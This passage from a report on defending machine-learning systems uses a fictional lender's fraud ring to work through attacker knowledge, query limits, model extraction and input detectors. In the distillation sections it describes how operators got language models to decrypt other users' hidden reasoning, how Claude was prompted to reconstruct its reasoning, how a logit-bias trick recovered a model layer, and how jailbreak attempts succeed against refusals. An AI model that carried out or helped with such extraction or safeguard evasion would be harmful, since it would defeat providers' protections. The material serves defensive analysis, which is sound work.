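The payout rule would not stop the lone applicant, who owns the account. A lender that faces both attackers needs both kinds of defence, and a lender that buys a defence against "fraud" in general may get the wrong kind. These calculations also assume that s stays constant. The ring sees up to 500 answers, so its later applications may succeed more often than its first.

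### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a deep-learning phishing detector that a security company had in everyday use. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to check. The researchers analysed these pages by hand and found that most were unlike anything in the training data. They examined 100 of the rest, whose screenshots they published, and found simple tricks that phishers had known for decades.

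This is good evidence that simple methods still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. The detector would have confidently classified a well-optimised attack page as harmless, so the experts would never have seen it. Incident databases are similarly limited to attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients, and call for forensic methods that could detect such attacks.

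Facebook's spam filter, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, suggests why attackers might not bother with gradient-based attacks. Its four layers mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as repeated querying, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. A gradient-based attack on the last layer would be of little use to a spammer whom the first layer had already blocked. The system also combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may not know which part stopped them, or that a model was involved at all. Apruzzese and colleagues don't say what share of spam each layer stops, and one of them worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta.

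### How much does imperfect knowledge cost an attacker?

An attacker who doesn't have the model can practise on a substitute, called a surrogate. Many experiments make this too easy by training the surrogate and the target model on the same data. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to judge pain from patients' faces. Someone who wants to get drugs could collect photographs and train a surrogate, but wouldn't have the hospital's photographs or know which categories of pain it uses.

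Richards and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers in which the attacker and the victim shared anywhere from none to all of their categories and training images. The attacker couldn't query the victim and had only one attempt. The researchers measured success by how far the victim's accuracy fell. Attacks could be much less successful when the attacker's data differed from the victim's, but success didn't rise steadily with overlap, and the pattern varied between datasets. The attacker therefore couldn't predict whether an attack would work, which matters to anyone who has to succeed. Adversarial training, which is meant to protect the victim, sometimes made the attack more successful when both sides used it.

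In a better method, the attacker hides random categories of the surrogate while computing the alteration, repeats this many times, and averages the results, so that the attack doesn't depend on a category the victim may lack. With this method the attacker could again estimate a reliable minimum success rate. The experiments also assumed both sides used the same network design.

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) also varied the design in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. DUMB stands for the source of the dataset, the model's architecture, and the balance between classes. They collected images from Bing and Google for three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and trained 72 models with three architectures and four class balances. They ran nearly 13,000 tests using seven computed attacks and six simple edits, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black box.

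The computed attacks worked much better when the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture, and most were almost useless when they didn't. Success also depended on the difficulty of the task. On the hardest task, telling men from women, the strongest attack succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions. When Alecci and colleagues compared each simple edit with each computed attack, the simple edit did better in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, and most often when the architectures differed.

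In one of their experiments, one class made up only 20% of the victim's training images. Disguising a member of that class as the common one was easy, while the reverse was extremely difficult. This matters to lenders because fraudulent applications are the rare class in most lending data, and fraudsters want them to look like the common one. The experiment used photographs, so the result may not carry over to loan forms unchanged, but it suggests that keeping the training data secret may protect a lender less against fraudulent applications disguised as legitimate ones than against the reverse.

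### A dispute over practicality

Researchers disagree most openly about network intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network's traffic and raise an alarm when it resembles an attack. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023, revised March 2026), elShehaby and Matrawy drew an attack tree, a diagram that starts from the attacker's goal and branches into everything the attacker would need to achieve it.

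Several of the branches look difficult for an outsider. The detector sends its alarms to the company's security staff, so the attacker never sees its output. Many published attacks alter the measurements that the detector computes from the traffic, but an outsider can only alter the traffic itself. Some measurements, such as the number of packets the victim sends back, depend on the victim's replies, so the attacker can't set them directly. The altered traffic must also do the intended damage and remain valid enough that the receiving computer doesn't discard it.

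elShehaby and Matrawy found three approaches in the literature that come close to meeting these conditions, and they object to each. One adds up to 100 random bytes to packets without any knowledge of the detector, but this can make the traffic easier to detect. Another infers what the detector is doing from response times and processor use, which also depend on how busy the network is. In the third, an attacker trains a surrogate on traffic captured from infected machines, but the published version assumes access to half of the victim's training data.

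These objections show that the attacks are unreliable, but unreliable attacks can still do harm. An attacker with thousands of infected machines may not mind if random padding exposes some of them. A wider objection is that real attackers don't compute gradients. Nasr and colleagues respond that such an attacker could test random changes and keep the ones that work best. This still requires a copy of the model or some kind of feedback.

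elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. They retrained three kinds of detector every day on a standard set of recorded traffic, without including any adversarial examples. Attacks that used the current model reduced accuracy substantially. When the researchers used the same knowledge a day later, after one round of retraining, every detector was more than 90% accurate.

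The experiment lasted three days, and the attackers did not account for the retraining. A determined attacker would account for it, as the attackers in the Gmail study did. Frequent retraining probably makes attacks take more effort, but there is no evidence here that it would stop an attacker who expects it.

### Should a defence be tailored to a known attacker?

The case for tailoring a defence to the attacker is mainly economic. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) call protection against omnipotent attackers "an enticing but unattainable objective" and argue that any improvement in security should be worth its cost. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. For the lender, hardening the model against every possible forgery could lower its accuracy by ten points, while a rule about bank accounts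 might be enough to ruin the ring's business.

The opposing case starts from Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many machine-learning defences have failed this test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and its attacks circumvented seven of them. Those seven had made gradients useless to an attacker without making the model much harder to fool, so attacks that got around this obstacle succeeded. Evtimov and colleagues report that, over several years, defences with high robust accuracy kept failing against attackers who knew how they worked.

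Those failures are evidence against tailoring a defence to an attacker's current method. They are weaker evidence against assuming limits on what an attacker can do, because the payout rule doesn't depend on how the ring produced its forgeries. Even so, a lender shouldn't assume the ring will keep using the same methods. If simple tricks stop working, fraudsters have a reason to try the more laborious ones that Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't find.

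One compromise is to test against a stronger attacker than anyone expects. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reports about 2,200 experiments in which the attacker knew everything about the detector, although the same researchers consider these attacks impractical. They reason that a defense that withstands such an attacker will do even better against a realistic one. This holds only if the realistic attacker is weaker in every respect. A fraudster who can invent a whole person may know nothing about the model, but has far more control over the input than the attacker in a typical experiment.

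A tailored defence can safely rely on limits that would still hold if the attacker had read a full description of the defence. Some are physical. An intruder can't directly set the measurements that describe the victim's replies, and a fraudster can't change a payroll provider's records without breaking into the provider or bribing someone there. Others are contractual. A lender that receives applications from a car dealer under a signed agreement knows who the dealer is, can cap the number of applications, and can sue. That protection disappears if someone steals the dealer's password, so the lender still has to check that the applications come from the dealer.

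Limits on money and time are less dependable. A large data breach could lower the price of a stolen identity within a week, and the ring that couldn't profit at $200 per application might profit at $50. The lender would need to recalculate whenever prices, loan sizes or its own checks change.

The lender can't safely assume that attackers don't know about the defence. Employees leave, rejected applicants compare notes, and the ring can work out a rule from which of its 500 applications succeed. If underwriters phone the employer only for loans above $3,000, fraudsters will soon ask for $2,900. The lender could instead phone employers about a random fifth of all first loans, so that even if the ring knew the policy, it couldn't predict which of its applications would get a call.

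## How much do limits on access, queries and outputs take away from an attacker?

The fraud ring with 500 stolen identities could learn something from every answer the lender gave it. An attacker without a copy of the model usually has to learn from the model's answers, so a defender can give out fewer of them, charge more for each, or make each less informative. These limits help less when an attack needs fewer answers, and researchers have sharply reduced the number needed.

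### How many queries an attack needs

An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient, which shows how the model's score changes as each part of the input changes. A black-box attacker can estimate it by trial and error. To find the effect of one number in the input, the attacker raises it slightly, lowers it slightly and compares the two scores:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)) / 2h.

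Here h is a small step, and eᵢ indicates that only the i-th number changes. The estimate takes two queries for every number in the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so one estimate takes about 301,000 queries. At 100 queries a day, that would take more than eight years, and most attacks need many estimates.

Attackers don't need to be this thorough. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020) recolours randomly placed squares of an image and keeps the changes that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. In tests, it typically fooled ordinary ImageNet classifiers in fewer than 200 queries, which would take less than two days at the same rate. Attacks that use only the model's predicted label usually need more queries, but most of the black-box methods that Grosse and colleagues reviewed needed no more than 1,000.

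A rate limit, which caps how many queries an account can send in a given time, is most useful where honest users need very few. A loan applicant, for example, has no good reason to apply 200 times. But a company that sorts photographs through a cloud service may send 200 queries in a second, and a cap high enough for this customer also easily allows the queries that Square Attack needs.

### What a lockout achieves

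A lockout closes an account after several failures. Evtimov and colleagues recommend it because, in their tests of deployed systems, attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. They suggest that once someone has sent several wrong inputs, the system stop passing inputs to the model and stop revealing its responses.

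Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. An attacker with 300 free attempts succeeds about 95% of the time. An attacker limited to five attempts per account succeeds on about 4.9% of accounts, and needs about 20 accounts on average to succeed once. The last column of the table assumes an account costs $10.

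| Attempts allowed per account | Chance of success per account | Accounts needed on average | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95.1% | 1.05 | $11 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 5.5 | $55 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 20.4 | $204 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 | $1,000 |

The attacker needs 100 attempts on average with or without the lockout. All the lockout does is force them to open a new account after every five failures, so the defence is worth what an account costs. If an account takes only a free email address, that is almost nothing. In general, with a gain of G from a success, a chance q of success per attempt and m attempts per account, the attack stops paying once an account costs more than

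G(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ).

For a $5,000 loan and a lockout after five attempts, this is about $245.

The calculation overstates the protection if the attacker learns from failures. What the attacker learns from one account still helps on the next, so the lockout slows the search without resetting it. A search of 200 queries would take 40 accounts at five queries each.

A lockout also depends on counting failed attempts. A face check at login can count mismatches, but no query to a photo-labelling service counts as a failure, so the service can only count queries or look for suspicious patterns in them.

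Lockouts affect honest people too. If each scan of an applicant's documents had an independent one-in-five chance of failing, about 32 applicants in 100,000 would fail five times in a row. In practice the failures aren't independent. A worn passport may fail every time, so the same people keep getting locked out. Anyone who knows a customer's username may also be able to lock that customer out by deliberately failing five times in their name.

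### What an account costs

The lender can make an account harder to get by asking for a credit card, an identity document or a cryptographic key. Raff and colleagues argue that such a barrier sets a minimum effort for an attack, provided that the barrier is harder to get past than the model. Recent disclosures from companies that sell access to language models suggest that this is hard to achieve.

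These disclosures concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its language model Claude without permission. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and says the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access from large networks of accounts. Whenever it banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

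OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar campaign against the company in July 2026. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users in two days, and then found related activity among more than 15,000 users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* cites a later Anthropic report alleging that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days.

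| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Anthropic, disclosed in February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Against Anthropic, over ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 |
| Against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July 2026 | over 4,000 | 16,000 | under 4 |

Some accounts in the first campaign were far busier than the average. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, which used only hundreds of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged thousands each. A cap per account might have hindered that traffic. But a cap would have had to allow fewer than four requests in two days to stop the July traffic against OpenAI, and paying customers would not accept that.

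Charging for access doesn't exclude these attackers either. A US advisory from September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), describes companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". At an invented price of $1 each, 24,000 accounts would cost $24,000. At the $200 that the fraud ring pays per application, they would cost $4.8 million. For comparison, DeepSeek has quoted a training cost of $5.6 million for one of its models, although the agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

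Attackers will use whichever kind of account is easiest to get. Anthropic found that they most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and schemes for start-ups, and it tightened verification for all three. Replacement accounts still seem easy to get. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation, and attackers would be unlikely to keep losing accounts at that rate if each one were hard to replace.

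OpenAI also complained to Congress about third-party routers and unauthorised resellers, in a letter of February 2026 quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Its new rules, dated 20 November 2026, require services that give others direct access to its models to get permission first, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). Ordinary applications that use a model for their own features are exempt. A reseller who opens accounts under false names will probably ignore the rule, but the rule might push legitimate routers to check their own customers.

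### Less informative answers

Suppose the lender's model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use. It multiplies each of d details on the form by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability of repayment:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

If the website displays p exactly, an attacker can undo the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

Each query then gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and b), so d + 1 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. With 20 details on the form, the attacker needs 21 queries. A form filled with zeros gives b, and changing one detail at a time from zero gives each weight. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues described this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

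If the website answers only yes or no, the attacker has to look for forms on the border between acceptance and refusal. They start with one accepted and one refused form, try the form halfway between, and keep halving the gap. Twenty halvings locate a point on the border to about one part in a million, and 20 such points determine the whole border, so the attack takes about 400 queries. No method could do much better at that precision, because a yes or no carries at most one bit of information and the attacker wants 20 numbers of 20 bits each. A score rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values and carries at most 6.7 bits, so the attacker would need at least about 60 queries.

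At $200 per application, the ring could copy the model for $4,200 if it saw exact scores, but it would need about $80,000 if it saw only yes-or-no answers. That is more than half of the $150,000 it made in the earlier example, and it would have only 100 identities left for the fraud. The ring could halve the $80,000 cost by accepting a precision of one part in a thousand, but it probably couldn't set every detail of an application freely, since some come from a credit bureau.

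Hiding a model's scores and returning only labels makes the model harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues collected 47 papers on copying image classifiers by querying them, and about half include an attack that uses only labels. They judge a copy by its accuracy on the original task, its fidelity (how often it agrees with the original) and its transferability (how often inputs made to fool the copy also fool the original). A rival lender would care most about accuracy. Fraudsters who use a copy to develop forgeries need only transferability, so a copy that is mediocre in other respects may be good enough for them.

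Some services also return an explanation, such as a map of the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Oliynyk and colleagues list such explanations as another output an attacker can use to train a copy of the model. A lender can't always withhold explanations, because American law entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons for the refusal.

The lender can also add random noise to the scores. Raff and colleagues recommend differential privacy for this, and say that it slows theft down without stopping it. They also suggest merging rare categories into a single "other" category, since unusual answers are the hardest to hide. If the lender draws fresh noise for every answer, an attacker can send the same form 100 times, average the results and cut the error tenfold. Limiting how many answers each person gets makes this averaging harder.

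### Copying part of a language model

Language models have far too many parameters to solve for in this way, but in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer exactly, apart from a choice of coordinates. A language model gives a score to every token, or fragment of text, that could come next. It calculates these scores by multiplying a much shorter internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix, which is the layer they recovered. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions, however many tokens there are. An attacker who collects more than h lists can count the directions to find h, and then work out the matrix.

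The companies' interfaces revealed only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, not the full list of scores, but they let customers add a bias to any token. The researchers used this bias to push different tokens to the top and recover the full list a few entries at a time. They copied the final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models for under $20, and estimated that copying the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

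OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack. A provider can block it by not letting customers combine biases and probabilities in the same request, which affects only the few who need both. The attack was far from producing a working copy, because it recovered only one layer, a small part of the model. It still shows that two features that look harmless can reveal much more together than either does alone.

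Providers now guard a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before it answers, more closely than any other output. OpenAI hides this reasoning from customers because a rival could use it as training data. Asianet Newsable reports that in an internal OpenAI study, models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries of it.

Hiding the reasoning has been difficult. As Tom's Hardware explains, the provider sends the customer an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and the customer's software returns it with the next request so that the provider doesn't have to store it. In July 2026, some operators took the encrypted text from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it. The system held the key, so they didn't have to break the encryption. OpenAI closed a pathway that had let someone replay another user's encrypted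 reasoning. Anthropic describes a cruder method that needs no encrypted text, in which DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports much stronger protection since then. In the company's own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates apply per request, 16,000 requests would have yielded about 8,600 pieces of reasoning before the changes and about 32 after. But OpenAI changed the model's training as well as the classifiers and interface around it, so the figures don't show how much the outside defences contributed.

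An advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI recommends a more aggressive measure: subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. The advisory also says that the companies doing the distilling already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets a worse answer without knowing it.

### Slower queries and attacks that expire

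A provider can also require computing time for each query. In a proof-of-work scheme, the user's computer must find a number that, combined with the query, produces a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) beginning with k zero bits. This takes about 2ᵏ guesses on average, while the provider can check the number with one calculation. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea by making the puzzle harder as a user's queries reveal more about the model. The paper reports that this increased the computation needed by up to 100 times for attackers and at most doubled it for ordinary users. The method doesn't alter the model or its answers.

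Computing time is cheap, however. A proof-of-work puzzle that takes ten seconds would annoy most people, but a million of them would take only about 2,800 processor-hours. At an assumed five cents an hour, that comes to $140, which a laboratory that trains language models could easily afford. An attacker could also spread the queries over thousands of accounts, so that no account obtained enough information to trigger a hard puzzle. Proof of work seems better suited to slowing down small attackers than to stopping well-funded ones.

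Retraining attacks the problem from the other end, by limiting how long a successful attack remains useful. Raff and colleagues describe quarterly retraining as a slow way of doing this. Suppose an attack takes T days and C dollars to prepare, then earns e dollars a day until the next retraining, which happens every R days. Even an attacker who starts immediately after one retraining makes a profit only if

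e(R − T) > C.

If an attack takes 10 days and $10,000 to prepare and then earns $1,000 a day, quarterly retraining still leaves the attacker about $70,000 in profit. The defender would have to retrain at least every 20 days to eliminate that profit. Even that would work only if retraining stopped the attack completely, and attacks often carry over from one model to another.

Expiry does much less against copying, because retraining the original doesn't disable a copy that somebody already has. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

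### Is a model worth stealing?

Raff and colleagues doubt that stealing a model is usually worthwhile. The thief spends time and money on a copy that is at best as good as the original, stays behind the model's owner, and risks being sued. They note that the open-source community reproduced much of an early GPT model's ability within about a year. Their main example is a translation service that would take more than 5,000 attacks to copy, one for each language pair.

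That number overstates the work a thief would have to do. The 101 languages make 5,050 pairs, but only 100 include English. A thief who copied those 100 could translate between any two of the languages by going through English, with some loss of quality. A thief who wanted to sell only translations between English and Japanese would need to copy only that pair.

The argument also assumes that the thief wants to replace the original. According to Anthropic, the laboratories targeted particular skills, such as coding and using software tools, and sometimes had Claude grade answers so that their own models could learn from the grades. NSA, CISA and FBI say that the laboratories drew on several companies' models at once. A developer that combines several sources with its own training won't necessarily end up with a model weaker than all of them.

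Distillation on this scale is good evidence that some developers consider it worthwhile, but the evidence for how much it saves is weaker. Anthropic says that distillation takes a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, and the agencies say much the same, but neither publishes a measured comparison. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories and uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

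The attributions also need some caution. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence linking the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot had denied that month making its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out months before GPT-5.

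Raff and colleagues are probably still right about most companies. A rival lender, for example, would gain little from copying a credit model fitted to someone else's customers. Their claim fails for the most capable language models, which cost a great deal to develop and can answer questions on almost any subject. It also fails when fraudsters want a copy only to practise on.

### Vetting people before giving them dangerous capabilities

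For some uses, limiting the number of queries isn't enough because a single successful one could do serious harm. Providers have begun to restrict such uses to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives users more access to advanced hacking skills as they become more trusted and validated. These skills are useful for finding and fixing flaws.

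OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applies this approach to a more capable model. OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra took control of the computer running a hardened browser when the browser opened a web page file. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. It also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk.

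OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with disallowed cyber tasks, it refused 91.5% of attempts. Refusals alone would not reliably stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 36% of the time. The real chance could be higher or lower, because the tests covered many different requests and OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitoring around the model.

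Vetting also makes the threat of being caught a stronger deterrent, because a security company that passes the checks has more to lose, in reputation and contracts, than someone using a stolen name. But OpenAI hasn't shown how often an impostor could pass, and a criminal might find it easier to take over a vetted account than to apply for one. Restricting access also helps only while others can't get the same abilities elsewhere. OpenAI warns that a second model could learn offensive skills from outputs that look harmless, and that model's developer might then release it without similar safeguards.

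### Who gets shut out

Stricter checks can turn away more honest people than attackers. Of the lender's 100,000 monthly applications, 1,000 are fraudulent. A check that stops 80% of the fraud but also rejects 2% of honest applicants would block 800 fraudulent applications and 1,980 honest ones. Many of the honest applicants it rejects would probably be young people or recent immigrants, who haven't had a bank account for long. Whether the check saves the lender money depends on how much more a fraud costs than a lost customer, but the lender's accounts won't include the harm to the people it turned away.

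OpenAI acknowledges similar problems with Astra. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and it warns that they may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, long-running tasks and some work that doesn't appear to involve cybersecurity.

Independent researchers are particularly exposed to these limits because their tests look like attacks. In early July 2026, researchers tested whether they could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. According to Tom's Hardware, they gave a stronger model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. They told the providers, and after the providers acknowledged the report, the attacks stopped working. OpenAI's new rules forbid extracting protected reasoning by reverse engineering or by getting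 around its safeguards, according to Infobae. Unless a provider makes an exception for good-faith testing, a rule like this could discourage the people who report such flaws.

Broad exclusions can also help the attackers they are meant to stop. Anthropic's ban on commercial access from China applies to every business there, and some presumably buy access from the same proxies as the distillers. This gives the proxies income, and the businesses' ordinary requests make the distillers' traffic harder to pick out.

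A stolen account sells for more if it can do more. A provider can reduce this resale value by tying the account to a cryptographic key stored on a physical device, which is harder to pass on than a password. The rightful owner can still rent out access.

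## Can malicious inputs be detected before they are acted on?

A fraudster who rents or steals a good account gets past every check on who may use the model, but the lender can still examine what the account sends. A detector is a program that flags suspicious inputs for the decision system to refuse, delay or check. Some detectors judge each input alone, while stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones, so it can reveal a search for an input that fools the model even when no single query looks wrong.

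### Scoring how unusual an input is

Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. The lender collects applications it trusts, works out what is normal, and flags any new application that lies too far from it. For a single detail, such as salary, the distance could be the number of standard deviations from the average. A better score also takes account of how details go together. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

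d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ is the list of averages, and Σ records how much each detail varies and how closely it moves with the others. Suppose salary and rent have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.6. One who is 1.5 above on salary and 1.5 below on rent has a distance of 4.7, although neither figure is unusual by itself.

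The score measures rarity, and many rare applicants are honest. A surgeon who rents a room near the hospital would get a high score. A fraudster who invents a salary can avoid one by inventing a matching rent. The ring with 500 stolen identities doesn't need to invent anything, since its applications describe real people with ordinary finances.

A detector can rely on a difference between natural and crafted inputs only if the attacker can't remove it. Computed attacks on images once seemed easier to spot because the alterations look like noise that natural photographs lack. But the attacker can search for an alteration that fools the model and that the detector also scores as normal.

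### What a false alarm rate means when attacks are rare

Suppose the lender's detector flags 90% of attacks and 1% of honest applications (its false alarm rate). The probability that a flagged application is an attack also depends on how many of the 100,000 monthly applications are attacks.

| Attacks per month | Attacks flagged | Honest applicants flagged | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
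| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |

In general, if t is the share of attacks that the detector flags, a the false alarm rate and p the share of applications that are attacks, then the share of alarms that are real is

tp / (tp + a(1 − p)).

With ten attacks a month, only about one alarm in 112 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or nine honest applicants in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, the lender would have to run about 33,000 applications known to be honest through the detector without an alarm.

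A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth having if each alarm leads only to a cheap check. Suppose there are ten attacks a month, and an underwriter paid $40 an hour spends ten minutes on each of the 1,009 flagged applications. Reviewing them costs about $6,700, and stopping nine frauds of $5,000 each saves $45,000. If the lender instead refused every flagged applicant, and an honest applicant were worth $200 on average, it would lose $200,000 in business to save the same $45,000.

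The lender can usually reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more attacks. This tradeoff is worst for attacks that resemble honest applications, which are the ones a careful fraudster will send.

### Attackers who know about the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten recently proposed detectors for image classifiers. Some used a second neural network to tell natural images from altered ones. Others used statistical tests, or blurred the image and checked whether the classifier's output changed.

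Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifiers without accounting for the detectors, using a stronger method than many of the original tests had used. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than researchers had believed. They then tailored an attack to each detector, with full knowledge of its parameters, and defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added only a little, and two helped only on simple images.

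One of the ten detectors was a separate network trained on natural and altered images. It flagged 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and the detector as one large network with an extra output for "altered", and searched for an image that would get the wrong digit without triggering that output. They succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector was weak even against attackers who ignored it, flagging 40% of natural images when set to flag 70% of altered ones. At that 40% rate, the lender would flag 39,600 honest applicants a month.

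Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker can evade a detector without knowing its parameters. They trained a substitute detector on other data and altered images to evade it, and those images also got past the original detector.

These detectors were early proposals tested on small networks, so their failure doesn't prove that a better detector is impossible. The more lasting lesson is that testing a detector on existing attacks shows only how it will perform against attackers who don't know about it.

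### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, with unlimited computing time, detecting that an image has been tampered with is almost equivalent to working out what it originally showed, although detection sounds easier.

Let x be an ordinary input and x̂ an altered version of it. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust on x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every x̂ within ε of x, either rejects x̂ or labels it correctly. Anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2:

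1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.

The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The input it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and x̂ is at most ε/2 from x, so that input is at most ε from x. The detector correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance of x. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

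The second step is impractical because nobody has an efficient way to search every input near a given one when the detector is a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector that works better than any practical classifier. Tramèr is sceptical because the construction needs no extra training data, and researchers don't know how to use unlimited computation during classification to improve robustness. Later gains at the top of the CIFAR-10 table came from synthetic data and computation during training, so they don't address his argument.

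Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. In 12 cases, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any yet built. One detector's reported figures implied 75% robust accuracy at a distance where the best classifier achieved 30%. Most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. For another detector, the permitted alteration was larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another. Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors.

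The factor of two is still an advantage for detection. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside data had a robust accuracy of about 79% when attackers could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Tramèr's reverse construction turns this classifier into a detector with the same robust accuracy at 8 steps. The detector rejects any image close to one that the classifier labels differently, but checking for such images requires an impractical search. The added protection would also affect honest users, because the detector could reject or mislabel up to 21% of unaltered images.

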